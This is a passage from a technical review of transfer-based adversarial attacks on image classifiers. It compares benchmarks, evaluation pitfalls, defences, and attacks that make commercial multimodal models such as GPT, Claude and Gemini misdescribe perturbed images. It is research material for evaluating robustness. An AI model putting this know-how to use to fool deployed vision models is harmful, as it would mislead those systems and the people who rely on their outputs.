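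One of the Ghost Networks entries also looks wrong. Ghost Networks scores 9.9% on Swin, lower than the plain iterative attack's 15.7%, although it does far better than the plain attack on the other three transformers. If the 9.9% is a typing error, the true average for Ghost Networks on the transformers is higher than 24.7%.

### How far the comparison goes

On these numbers, the best tuned ResNet-50 beats the best fusion attack by 27 points. Part of the gap comes from the choice of ensemble, since all the fused surrogates are convolutional and all the targets in the recomputed average are transformers. In the same benchmark, Token Gradient Regularization, an attack made on ViT alone that scales and masks gradients inside the transformer, fooled PiT, Visformer and Swin 68.5% of the time on average. Equal-weight fusion of the four convolutional networks fooled the same three 61.8% of the time.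 An ensemble that included a transformer would probably have done much better.

OPS, the best attack on the transformers, uses neither tuning nor fusion. It applies random transformations and perturbations to the input before computing gradients, and it reached a 94.8% success rate from an untuned ResNet-50. Attacks of this kind often average the gradient over many copies of the image at each step, and the benchmark's success rates do not reflect that extra computation. Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks within a category and then testing how well categories combine, but their benchmark does not include the second step.

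Liu, Guo and Gao found that the Distribution Relevant Attack slightly lowered a plain iterative attack's success on Visformer and Swin. In TransferAttack, however, it raises the momentum attack's success from 26.2% to 88.7% on Visformer and from 28.1% to 86.4% on Swin. Momentum alone is unlikely to explain this difference, so testers should rerun the method on their own models before relying on either result.

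### Combined attacks in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues grouped 30 transfer attacks by whether they change the input image, the optimisation, the loss on inner features or the surrogate model. They split the last group into tuning and fusion. Tuning was the strongest subcategory overall, including for targeted attacks. The Distribution Relevant Attack, LGV and the Bayesian attack brought large gains, while Ghost Networks and a baseline that adds random noise to the weights gained much less. Zheng and colleagues caution that the successful methods need extra computation for fine-tuning.

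The best single untargeted attack was the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently before computing the gradient. It was only slightly ahead of the Bayesian attack, the best targeted attack. On the four transformers in TransferAttack, SIA averages a 74.2% success rate with an untuned ResNet-50 as the surrogate, about the same as Adversarial Weight Tuning.

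Zheng and colleagues also combined 15 of the attacks in pairs. Of the 105 possible pairs, they ran 98 and marked the rest as incompatible. Pairs that included SIA averaged 75.1%. The best pair joined SIA with logit averaging and reached 78.5%, followed by SIA with the Common Weakness Attack at 77.1%. Pairing SIA with LGV or the Bayesian attack did worse, although tuning was the stronger subcategory when each attack ran alone.

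They tentatively suggest that when SIA flips, shifts or rescales blocks of an image, the result may be too unusual for the sampled networks in LGV and the Bayesian attack to handle, which makes their gradients less useful. The separately trained networks in a fusion attack might handle such images better.

Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by measuring how accurately the sampled networks classify images transformed by SIA. A simpler possibility is that SIA and tuning overlap because both reduce overfitting to a single network, while fusion adds other architectures. The best pair is only 3.4 points above the average for pairs with SIA, so the difference to be explained is small.

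The comparison between tuning and fusion needs four cells, with one or several surrogates, each either tuned or untuned. TransferAttack's results on the transformers fill three of them:

| | Untuned | Best tuned |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 22.8 | 82.0 |
| Four surrogates | 54.4 | Not tested |

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* argues for tuning surrogates as well as fusing them, because earlier fusion research improved how surrogates are combined but left the surrogates themselves unchanged. Some evidence already supports doing both, since Li, Bai and colleagues improved transfer by fusing ghost networks made from several base networks.

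### Rankings that depend on the budget

BlackboxBench helps explain why results for the Distribution Relevant Attack differ so much between studies. Zheng and colleagues varied the perturbation budget and found that success rose with it at about the same rate for most attacks. But four attacks, including the Distribution Relevant Attack, were far ahead at large budgets and fell behind more sharply at small ones.

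Zheng and colleagues explain that these four attacks try to make the image look less like its true class, which requires visible changes. Most attacks raise the loss with irregular noise. On a photograph of a dam, LGV changed the label to "groyne", a similar structure, with a budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 2.5 brightness levels). The four attacks failed at that budget, and the target model still focused on the dam. At 0.04, about 10 levels, they shifted its focus to other parts of the image.

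A method that leads at a perturbation budget of 16/255 may be a poor choice at 4/255, and testing at only one budget cannot show this. The 16/255 budget in TransferAttack favours methods that need large perturbations.

### Stronger baselines in TA-Bench

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked whether published gains remain when the basic attack is improved. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, uses ten surrogates, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classifies correctly. It reports the targets' average accuracy under attack rather than a success rate, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

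The researchers first searched for the best combination of existing input changes and momentum rules. The best one adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a variant of momentum. It computes only one gradient per step, yet the targets' average accuracy across all ten surrogates was 42.4% under this attack, compared with 91.6% under the plain iterative attack. Adding more transformations did not always help. Rescaling the pixel values as well made the attack slightly weaker, with accuracy at 43.1%, perhaps because the images became too unlike real photographs.

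Li and colleagues then applied the tuning methods to ResNet-50 with both the plain attack and this stronger one. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the nine other networks.

| Surrogate or method | Plain iterative attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untuned | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| Skip Gradient Method | 72.6 | 32.0 |
| LGV | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Bayesian attack | 63.4 | 27.1 |
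| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | 48.6 | 51.1 |

The adversarially trained surrogate and the Distribution Relevant Attack are far ahead with the plain attack but do worse than an untuned ResNet-50 with the stronger one. The Bayesian attack lowers accuracy by 24.4 points with the plain attack but by only 8.6 with the stronger attack. A tuning paper that tests only with a plain iterative attack therefore overstates what a competent attacker would gain from tuning, and may recommend a change that weakens the attack.

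The Distribution Relevant Attack ranks last here but first among the tuning methods in TransferAttack. The two benchmarks use different budgets and optimisers. The smaller budget probably explains part of the difference in rank, since results in BlackboxBench are sensitive to budget.

TA-Bench comes from the same four researchers who invented the Bayesian attack, which performed best among the benchmark's methods for training the surrogate. To make the comparison fair, they tuned every method's settings on 500 separate images, but they chose those settings using the same networks that served as targets in the table. They therefore also tested the attacks on 15 other networks and reached the same conclusions, except that on ConvNeXt-B, Linear Backpropagation became the strongest attack.

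That exception shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. In the main test, Linear Backpropagation on ConvNeXt-B cut the average accuracy of the other networks to 18.8%, compared with 27.1% for the best tuned ResNet-50. Each average leaves out its own surrogate, so the targets differ slightly, but the gap is too large to come from that alone. TA-Bench has no category for fusing separately trained networks, so it cannot rank tuning against fusion.

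### Queries to the target

Some ensemble attacks use the target's outputs to adjust the fusion. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced BASES, which uses them to update the weight of each surrogate. Earlier fusion attacks usually gave every surrogate the same weight. Because BASES relies on the target's outputs, it is not a transfer attack in the strict sense.

Zheng and colleagues found BASES among the most efficient query-based attacks. BASES and three other attacks that use surrogates reached high success rates with fewer queries than attacks that rely on queries alone, and BASES also kept working at small budgets.

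Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, asked whether such attacks work because of the queries. They compared ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and argued that earlier tests were biased towards easy conditions. Those tests had paid too little attention to the choice of surrogates, had rarely used robust targets and had not checked whether refining the attack with queries was necessary. *TransferBench* also lists 20 surrogates for BASES but only three or four for most other attacks, so the original papers' results do not separate the effect of the method from the effect of a larger pool.

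Brau and colleagues' benchmark includes surrogates similar to the target, surrogates from different families and robust targets, and it gives the attacks the same query budgets. Attacks transferred well from similar surrogates, but success fell sharply when the ensemble's surrogates came from different families. Refining the weights never beat simple averaging. Brau and colleagues report that an attacker who only checks whether an example fools the target, without updating any weights, does better than one who uses the target's outputs to refine the attack.

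The two benchmarks' results are compatible because they use different baselines. BlackboxBench compares BASES with query attacks that mostly have no surrogates, while TransferBench compares it with surrogate attacks that use no query feedback. Together, the results suggest that most of BASES's success comes from its surrogates.

Checking for success itself raises the success rate, because the attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt on an image had a 30% chance of working and attempts were independent, at least one of five would work 83% of the time. Katzir and Elovici's experiments showed that attempts on the same image are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. A success rate after several checked attempts is still not comparable to one for a single unchecked attempt.

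### Errors that spoil comparisons

**Unequal computation.** An attack may do better only because it averages over more gradients. Variance Tuning, for example, computes gradients at 20 noisy copies of the image in each step. When Li and colleagues gave a simple attack the same noise and the same number of gradients, it beat Variance Tuning. Two other attacks of this kind also lost to baselines given equal computation. If an attack's lead disappears when the baseline gets the same number of gradient evaluations, that suggests the lead came from the extra computation.

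Tuning and fusion spend computation at different times, which makes them harder to compare. If fine-tuning takes $C$ gradient evaluations and the tester attacks $N$ images with $K$ surrogates and $T$ steps, the cost per image is

$$\frac{C}{N} + K \cdot T$$

Ten epochs of LGV on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images take about 12.8 million evaluations. Spread over 1,000 test images, that is 12,800 per image, plus 10 for the attack, compared with 40 per image for fusing four downloaded networks. LGV takes fewer evaluations in total only above about 430,000 test images. If someone has already published the tuned weights, the tester can download them, as with the networks for fusion, and needs only the 10 evaluations per image for the attack.

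Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks reach about their best result by 50 steps and stay there. Momentum attacks and the Common Weakness Attack peak at 10 steps and then get worse, probably because the accumulated gradients push the attack in the wrong direction. Comparing every method at 50 steps therefore puts momentum attacks at a disadvantage. A sign of this problem is that success on the targets falls as the number of steps grows. Using smaller steps, or resetting the momentum every few steps for the Common Weakness Attack, brought the results at 50 steps close to or above the best results at 10.

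**Old model weights.** Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, has updated its ResNets with weights that are more robust than the old ones because they were trained with stronger augmentation. An attack tested on the old weights can look stronger than it would on the current ones. The problem can be detected by checking whether the target's clean accuracy matches the accuracy listed for the current weights.

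Wang and colleagues recommend the library's default weights. These are sensible for targets but may be a poor choice for surrogates, because heavy augmentation made surrogates worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

**Unsaved images.** Attacks compute with decimal pixel values, while image files store whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Saving an image can therefore change each value by up to half a level, which is small relative to a budget of 16 levels but a quarter of a budget of 2. A budget set on a 0-to-1 scale may not equal a whole number of levels. For example, 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so rounding up to 8 breaks the limit, while rounding down to 7 leaves 8% of it unused. JPEG compression alters the pixels further.

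Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. If saving and reloading the images lowers the success rate, the original rate included attacks that do not work when delivered as image files.

Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their input, but many studies feed adversarial examples directly into the target model, which preserves the perturbation exactly. When Li and colleagues tested both approaches, the plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 fooled the targets 12.2% of the time with each model's normal preprocessing and 13.8% without it. Skipping preprocessing therefore overstated the attack's success rate by about an eighth.

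Counting surrogates as targets inflates the average success rate by including a few rates near 100%. A less obvious version of this error is to include another model with the surrogate's architecture, or a closely related one, among the targets. Reporting the success rate for each target separately exposes both errors.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that researchers mostly test black-box attacks against weak defences, and that earlier conclusions about transfer do not hold against the stronger models on RobustBench. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) covered a wider range of targets, testing 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision. Attack rankings based only on ordinary networks should not be assumed to hold for defended ones.

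**Overshooting.** *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, 2023) describes a robust source model paired with a weak target. Fooling the source takes a large perturbation, which easily fools the target too. The high success rate makes the robust model look like a better source than it is, because a much smaller perturbation would have fooled the target. This problem is clearest in attacks that stop as soon as they fool the surrogate, because their perturbations vary in size. Comparing success rates at equal perturbation sizes reveals it.

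### Reporting checklist

A report on a transfer test should contain:

- the exact weights, training recipe and clean accuracy of every surrogate and target
- the number of images, how the tester chose them, and whether the success rate excludes images that the target already misclassifies
- a separate success rate for each target, with surrogates left out of every average
- the type of perturbation budget, its size in brightness levels, and results for at least two sizes
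- the step size, the number of steps and the momentum setting, with a check that more steps do not lower success
- the number of gradient evaluations per image, with any fine-tuning listed separately
- a baseline that uses the same computation, input transformations and momentum
- results on saved and reloaded images, with the target's normal preprocessing
- the number of queries to the target, including those that only check for success
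- the spread of results over several random seeds and, for fusion, several sets of surrogates

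## Where transfer fails

A transfer attack can fool its surrogates almost every time and still fail on the target. This happens most often when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, when the target has a defence against adversarial examples, or when the target is a commercial system whose design is secret. In all three cases, published success rates depend heavily on how researchers defined success.

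### Targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues ran their targeted tests with the same 1,000 images, 13 models and budget of 16/255 as their untargeted ones, but with 300 steps instead of 10. The target for each image is a wrong label supplied by the dataset. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent. The transformer column is the average over ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, recomputed from the benchmark's results.

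| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Four transformers | Adversarially trained model | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight fusion | 99.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| SVRE | 9.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| AdaEA | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Bayesian attack | 97.1 | 40.7 | 0.3 | 40.5 |
| SASD-WS | 90.5 | 38.0 | 0.2 | 42.2 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 73.7 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 23.2 | 45.2 | 37.7 |

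In the targeted test, equal-weight fusion scored between 98.9% and 99.7% on three of its four surrogates, but no transformer assigned the chosen label to more than 0.9% of the images. In the untargeted test, fusing the same four networks fooled the transformers 54.4% of the time.

The fourth surrogate, VGG-16, gives the attacker's chosen label only 40.4% of the time. The fusion rule may be the reason. Wang and colleagues describe the baseline as averaging probabilities, which neglects any surrogate that a targeted attack has not yet fooled.

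SVRE and AdaEA fail even on their own surrogates, so their low scores don't measure transfer. Their settings come from short untargeted attacks and probably don't suit a 300-step targeted attack.

### Why a chosen label is harder than any wrong label

Write $z_c$ for the target model's logit for class $c$. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class overtakes the true class $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class $y^*$ overtakes all the others:

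$$\text{untargeted:}\;\; \max_{c \neq y} z_c > z_y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\;\; z_{y^*} > \max_{c \neq y^*} z_c$$

Suppose a surrogate and a target network both assign a photograph of a cat logits of 8 for "tabby cat", 6.5 for "lynx" and 1 for "truck", and the attacker wants it classified as "truck". On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers "tabby cat" by 4 and raises "truck" by 8, so the logits become 4, 6.5 and 9 and the attack succeeds. If only half of this effect carries over to the target, its logits become 6, 6.5 and 5, and it classifies the photograph as "lynx". This error is enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one. In this example, the target's top class changes to "lynx" once 38% of the effect carries over, and to "truck" once 69% does.

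The shared-features account leads to the same conclusion. An untargeted attack can succeed by weakening the patterns that indicate the true class, after which different networks may predict different wrong classes. A targeted attack must also add patterns that the target model associates with the chosen class. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns exist by training new networks on relabelled images, which taught them to classify real photographs. But an attack does not have to use these patterns. With 300 steps, it can fool its surrogates with patterns that affect only those models.

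The rest of the table supports this explanation, since the attacks that limit overfitting do far better, even from a single surrogate. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step and uses an untuned ResNet-50. Its average on the transformers is 73.7%, close to the 79.6% it achieves in the untargeted test with 10 steps. A chosen label is harder to produce, but on ordinary networks a strong attack with enough steps can make up most of the difference. (Wang and colleagues name another method, Everywhere Attack, as the best of its group, but its overall average is 41.3%, against 56.6% for L2T.)

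Sharpness-Aware Self-Distillation with Weight Scaling (SASD-WS) tunes a single network to act as an ensemble. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation to find a flatter loss surface, and self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs. It then scales the network's weights so that it approximates the average of many pruned copies, which each have some weights deleted. In a single linear layer, for example, deleting each weight with a probability of 10% gives the same average output as multiplying every weight by 0.9, but in a deep network the match is only approximate.

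SASD-WS averages 42.2% over all 13 models, narrowly beating the Bayesian attack, which does slightly better on the transformers. Both stay at or below 0.3% on the adversarially trained model, probably because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the patterns these attacks add.

OPS is the exception. It makes the adversarially trained model give the attacker's chosen label 45.2% of the time, and it succeeds 36.3% of the time against randomised smoothing and 39.1% against DiffPure. A perturbation that survives the random changes OPS makes to the image probably consists of coarse patterns that defended models also use. Oddly, OPS does worse on ordinary networks such as VGG-16 (19.7%) than on defended ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that all targeted attacks have limited effect on defences, which does not fit the OPS results, so a tester should repeat the experiment before relying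 on them.

### Is untargeted success only distortion?

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that untargeted tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, because a perturbation of that size can damage an image enough to confuse any network, whether or not the networks share a weakness. The researchers therefore also ran targeted versions of seven attacks at 16/255, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and attacking ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. OPS averaged 11.7% success, and no other attack exceeded 1.6%. At 4/255, the best average was 0.3%.

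These results probably understate targeted transfer. The attacks ran for 10 steps, compared with 300 in Wang and colleagues' test, and several failed on the surrogate itself. Adversarial Weight Tuning produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 only 13.6% of the time, and BFA 27.0%. The researchers attribute the low rates mainly to poor transfer rather than failed optimisation, but for these two attacks the optimisation usually failed.

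The argument about distortion also has a problem. The main evidence is that a plain iterative attack at 16/255 fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time when the surrogate was an adversarially trained Swin-B, but only 6.2% of the time when it was an ordinary ResNet-50. Both perturbations had the same budget, so if distortion alone caused the errors, the ResNet-50 perturbation should have caused many more. A likelier explanation is that the robust surrogate's perturbations change features that other networks also use, as in the earlier comparison of robust and ordinary surrogates.

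Large ensembles can also achieve targeted transfer at smaller budgets. In Liu and colleagues' scaling-law study, the strongest attack on ordinary classifiers at 8/255 made the targets output "car" between 58% and 79% of the time and "ship" between 62% and 77%. These results are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' because "car" and "ship" are broad, familiar classes, whereas Wang and colleagues' dataset assigns a different label to each image.

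The perturbations also became easier for people to interpret as the ensemble grew. Liu and colleagues' pictures show traces of fur when the chosen class is "cat" and feathers when it is "bird", so a perturbation that works on many networks seems to contain faint but recognisable features of the chosen class. Liu and colleagues say the attack begins to resemble image generation when the perturbation budget is large. As these features become more visible, it is less clear that the target model is wrong to predict the chosen class.

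### What 40% means on a defended model

As the first section noted, most untargeted attacks score about 40% on Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which probably reflects errors on clean images. The benchmark's tables do not list the model's clean error rate, but the weakest attacks give a rough estimate, because an ineffective perturbation leaves most answers unchanged. The lowest score of any attack on this model is 38.4%, and the attacks that are weakest on other networks score between 39% and 41% here, so the clean error rate is probably about 39%.

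If the model misclassifies a share $c$ of the clean images, and those images stay misclassified, then a published success rate $r$ means that the attack fooled the following share of the images the model originally got right:

$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

The table applies this formula with $c = 39\%$. All numbers are in per cent.

| Untargeted attack | Published success rate | Estimated share of correctly classified images fooled |
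|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative, ResNet-50 | 39.7 | 1 |
| Momentum, ResNet-50 | 40.6 | 3 |
| Equal-weight fusion, four networks | 43.4 | 7 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 50.5 | 19 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 36 |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | 70.8 | 52 |

Most attacks barely transfer to this model, but a few do. Changing the assumed clean error by one point moves the fusion estimate by about 1.5 points, which is too little to change this result. The targeted results show the same pattern, with six of the seven attacks in the table scoring at most 0.3% on this model. These scores do not depend on the assumed clean error, because a clean error would match the chosen label in only about one image in 2,500.

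The other defences in the benchmark need the same check. On randomised smoothing, the plain iterative attack scores 26.2% and fusion 31.4%, so clean errors probably account for most of both scores. On HGD, which removes perturbations with a trained denoising network, the plain attack scores 5.9%, so clean errors cannot be much higher than that. Fusion scores 63.0% on HGD and OPS scores 98.1%, so nearly all of their success there must be real transfer.

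### Transfer between adversarially trained classifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* excludes clean errors by testing only images that every classifier under comparison gets right. Its main tests use 500 such images, a budget of 4/255 and one surrogate at a time. Seven attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 between 0.4% and 2.2% of the time, even though the two share an architecture. In the other direction, the rates were between 1.4% and 6.4%.

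Robust networks are more vulnerable to attacks crafted on one another. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of a plain iterative attack among four adversarially trained classifiers. Bold numbers are for direct attacks on a network.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2** | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | **14.2** | 7.4 | 5.0 |
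| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | **42.0** | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | **32.4** |

A fair comparison has to account for how hard each target is to fool. Examples made on another robust network achieve between 10% and 32% of the direct attack's success, while the plain attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 to its robust counterpart achieves about 1%. OPS averages 5.9% among the robust networks, barely more than the plain attack's 5.8%.

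An attacker with one robust network fools another about once in 17 attempts at a perturbation budget of 4/255, close to the 4.2 extra errors per 100 images that Fenaux and colleagues found at the same budget. The study's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is therefore too strong for these classifiers, though the researchers warn that the risk could grow as attacks improve.

The same pattern appears in systems that answer questions about images. The researchers kept the language model fixed and changed only the visual encoder, which turns an image into numbers. Examples made on the ordinary encoder, CLIP, fooled systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time, while examples made on one robust encoder fooled systems with the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. Direct attacks on the robust encoders succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time, so some transferred examples worked nearly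 as well as direct ones. But the three robust encoders are all fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and their shared starting weights may explain part of the transfer between them.

### Transfer between purifiers

A purifier changes the image before a classifier sees it, to remove any perturbation. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. Diffusion-based purifiers, such as DiffPure, add noise and then use an image-generating model to remove it. The researchers attacked eight purifiers using examples made through a ninth, a short diffusion purifier called DDIM. The table shows error rates, in per cent, on five of the targets. SSNI and ContrastDiff are diffusion-based.

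| Purifier on the target | No attack | Attack that ignores purifiers | Attack through an averaging filter | Attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

The published average of 80.4% for the DDIM attack includes a classifier with no purifier. Excluding that classifier, the average is 79.5%, and about 7 points of that are errors that the purifiers cause on clean images. The rate is still very high for a budget of 4/255.

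Whether a perturbation transfers depends in large part on the surrogate. A diffusion purifier removes most of a perturbation optimised through an averaging filter, because that perturbation only had to survive blurring. Optimising through the diffusion purifier instead produces a perturbation that also survives weaker cleaning.

However, every system in this test used the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind the purifier, and the attacker had its weights. The researchers reply that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer, since examples made through the averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. So the purifier matters, but the 80.4% figure still comes from an attacker who knew the target's classifier and lacked only its purifier. An attacker in the strict transfer setting would probably do worse.

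Purification is not a safe defence in the strict setting either, at least at larger perturbation budgets. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, untargeted OPS examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, without any purifier, fooled DiffPure 88.9% of the time at a budget of 16/255. The plain iterative attack fooled it 8.7% of the time.

### Many ordinary surrogates against defended targets

The scaling-law study suggests that enough ordinary surrogates can make up for the lack of a defended one. Liu and colleagues used the same pool of 64 ordinary classifiers and the same targeted attack at 8/255 on six defended systems. Adding surrogates raised success by more than 70 points on HGD, more than 30 on DiffPure and more than 20 on the adversarially trained networks, although the study's introduction lists the gain on defended models as "over 10%". Because the attack was targeted, clean errors cannot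 explain these gains.

Liu and colleagues' result seems to contradict the near-zero transfer from ordinary to robust networks, but they used up to 64 surrogates instead of one, and twice the budget. Their two adversarially trained targets also used methods published in 2016 and 2017. One method trains on one-step adversarial examples and the other on examples made on other networks. Both generally give less protection than the stronger training used for current robust models.

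Liu and colleagues claim that adding surrogates "can break state-of-the-art defenses" such as DiffPure and adversarial training. The evidence for this is stronger for purifiers than for adversarial training. A perturbation that fools many ordinary networks is more likely to contain coarse, recognisable features, which also survive purification. It is unknown whether 64 ordinary surrogates would be effective against a modern robust classifier. A single defended surrogate worked far better than an ordinary one for Fenaux and colleagues, and it takes much less computation than 64 ordinary surrogates.

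### Commercial models

The first tests on commercial systems used cloud services that return labels for an image, so success was easy to define. In the experiments described earlier on services from Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Google, success rates with perturbations of at most 16/255 ranged from under 14% to over 80%, depending mainly on the service and the surrogate.

Recent tests use multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. These models do not choose from a fixed list of labels, so researchers ask for a description of the image and have another language model judge the description. The rates below do not apply to images designed to bypass a model's safety training, which serve a different purpose.

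Liu and colleagues tested six commercial models with examples made on 12 public image encoders. In their more lenient measure, an attack succeeded if GPT-4 judged that the description mentioned the chosen object. The table gives the success rates on this measure for four of the models, in per cent, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird | Average at 16/255 | Average at 8/255 |
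|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 52 | 91 | 89 | 97 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | 55 | 92 | 86 | 97 | 86 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 50 | 82 | 82 | 83 | 78 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 42 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 73 | 38 |

The study's main claim, a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, holds for three of the five chosen objects. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the hardest of the six commercial models to fool, but attacks on it still succeeded 73% of the time. At 8/255, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest average success rate.

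The choice of object mattered more than the choice of model. "Car" had the lowest success rate on every model tested. A perturbation can spread textures such as fur and feathers over any picture, but people recognise cars mostly by their shape, which may be harder to add.

The lenient measure counts any mention of the object, so a description of a faint, cat-like pattern over a building could count as a success, even though the description is fairly accurate. The stricter measure also requires that the description not mention noise, low quality or modification. Under this measure, with perturbations limited to 8/255, Liu and colleagues report success rates of over 30% for most of the chosen objects.

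### Newer commercial models

Two studies from 2026 instead test whether an attack can make a commercial model describe one photograph as if it were another, unrelated one. The model describes both the adversarial image and the unrelated photograph, and GPT-4o scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the score is at least 0.5 in one study, or above 0.5 in the other. Both studies use 1,000 pairs of photographs and a budget of 16/255.

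Yuan, Mao and colleagues published *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* in May 2026. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models.) Jia, Qin and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The table gives the success rates of each study's own attack, in per cent.

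| Model | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not tested | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not tested | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8 | Not tested |
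| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not tested | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested | 81.2 |

The 23-point gap for GPT-5.4 comes mostly from differences between the attacks, not the testing. Both studies also ran an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, and measured nearly the same success rates, 37.9% and 38.3% on GPT-5.4 and 62.9% and 63.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack success rate against a commercial model therefore reflects the best attack so far, and it can rise within months without any change to the model.

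The Claude models no longer have the relative advantage they had in the scaling-law study. In both 2026 studies, they are easier to fool than the GPT models, and among the five newest models in August, only Gemini 3.7 Flash was easier to fool than Claude Opus 5.

Jia and colleagues' attack succeeds less often on the newer GPT and Claude models than on their predecessors, but the newer models may not be more robust. Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by measuring success on the six older commercial models, so the rates on those models benefit from feedback that the strict transfer setting rules out. They did not use the five newest models to choose these settings, so the average success rate of 66.7% on those five is a better estimate of how well the attack transfers than the 75.0% average on the older six. Two earlier attacks averaged 42% and 45% on the five newest models.

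Turning on reasoning mode made little difference in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning begins, so further reasoning cannot recover the original content.

Simple cleaning of the image gave some protection against the attack. Jia and colleagues tested six input defences on 100 pairs of photographs and averaged the results over the six older models. The attack's success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression, and to 58.7% with DISCO, a learned method that was the most effective defence. The rate without a defence was 10 points above the average on all 1,000 pairs, so these 100 pairs were easier than most, and the drops are more informative than the rates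 themselves.

### Can the judge be trusted?

A language model used as a judge may find similarity where there is none. The weak attacks in both studies help check for this. Four older attacks in Yuan and colleagues' comparison scored at most 1% on all six standard commercial models, so the judge rarely reports a match by chance for those models. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the same four attacks scored between 9% and 16%. Yuan and colleagues' own attack scored 28.0% on Gemma 3, but the judge might have given up to half of that score to almost any attack. A tester should run the judge on unmodified images for every model.

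The 0.5 threshold is also generous, because two descriptions can reach it by sharing a main subject even if they differ in many other ways. The average similarity on the five newest models was 0.54, which suggests that many successes were partial matches.

The same method can look strong in one kind of test and weak in the other. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the attack from the scaling-law study scored 0% on all six standard commercial models. These models were newer than those in the scaling-law study, and the attack may have used fewer surrogates. The goal was also harder, because an attack had to reproduce the content of a specific photograph, not just add one familiar object.

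### What commercial results imply about shared features

The companies do not publish the designs of their image encoders, so the explanation for these results is indirect. Public image encoders such as CLIP are trained on very large collections of images and captions. Commercial models are probably trained on similar data, so they may rely on many of the same features.

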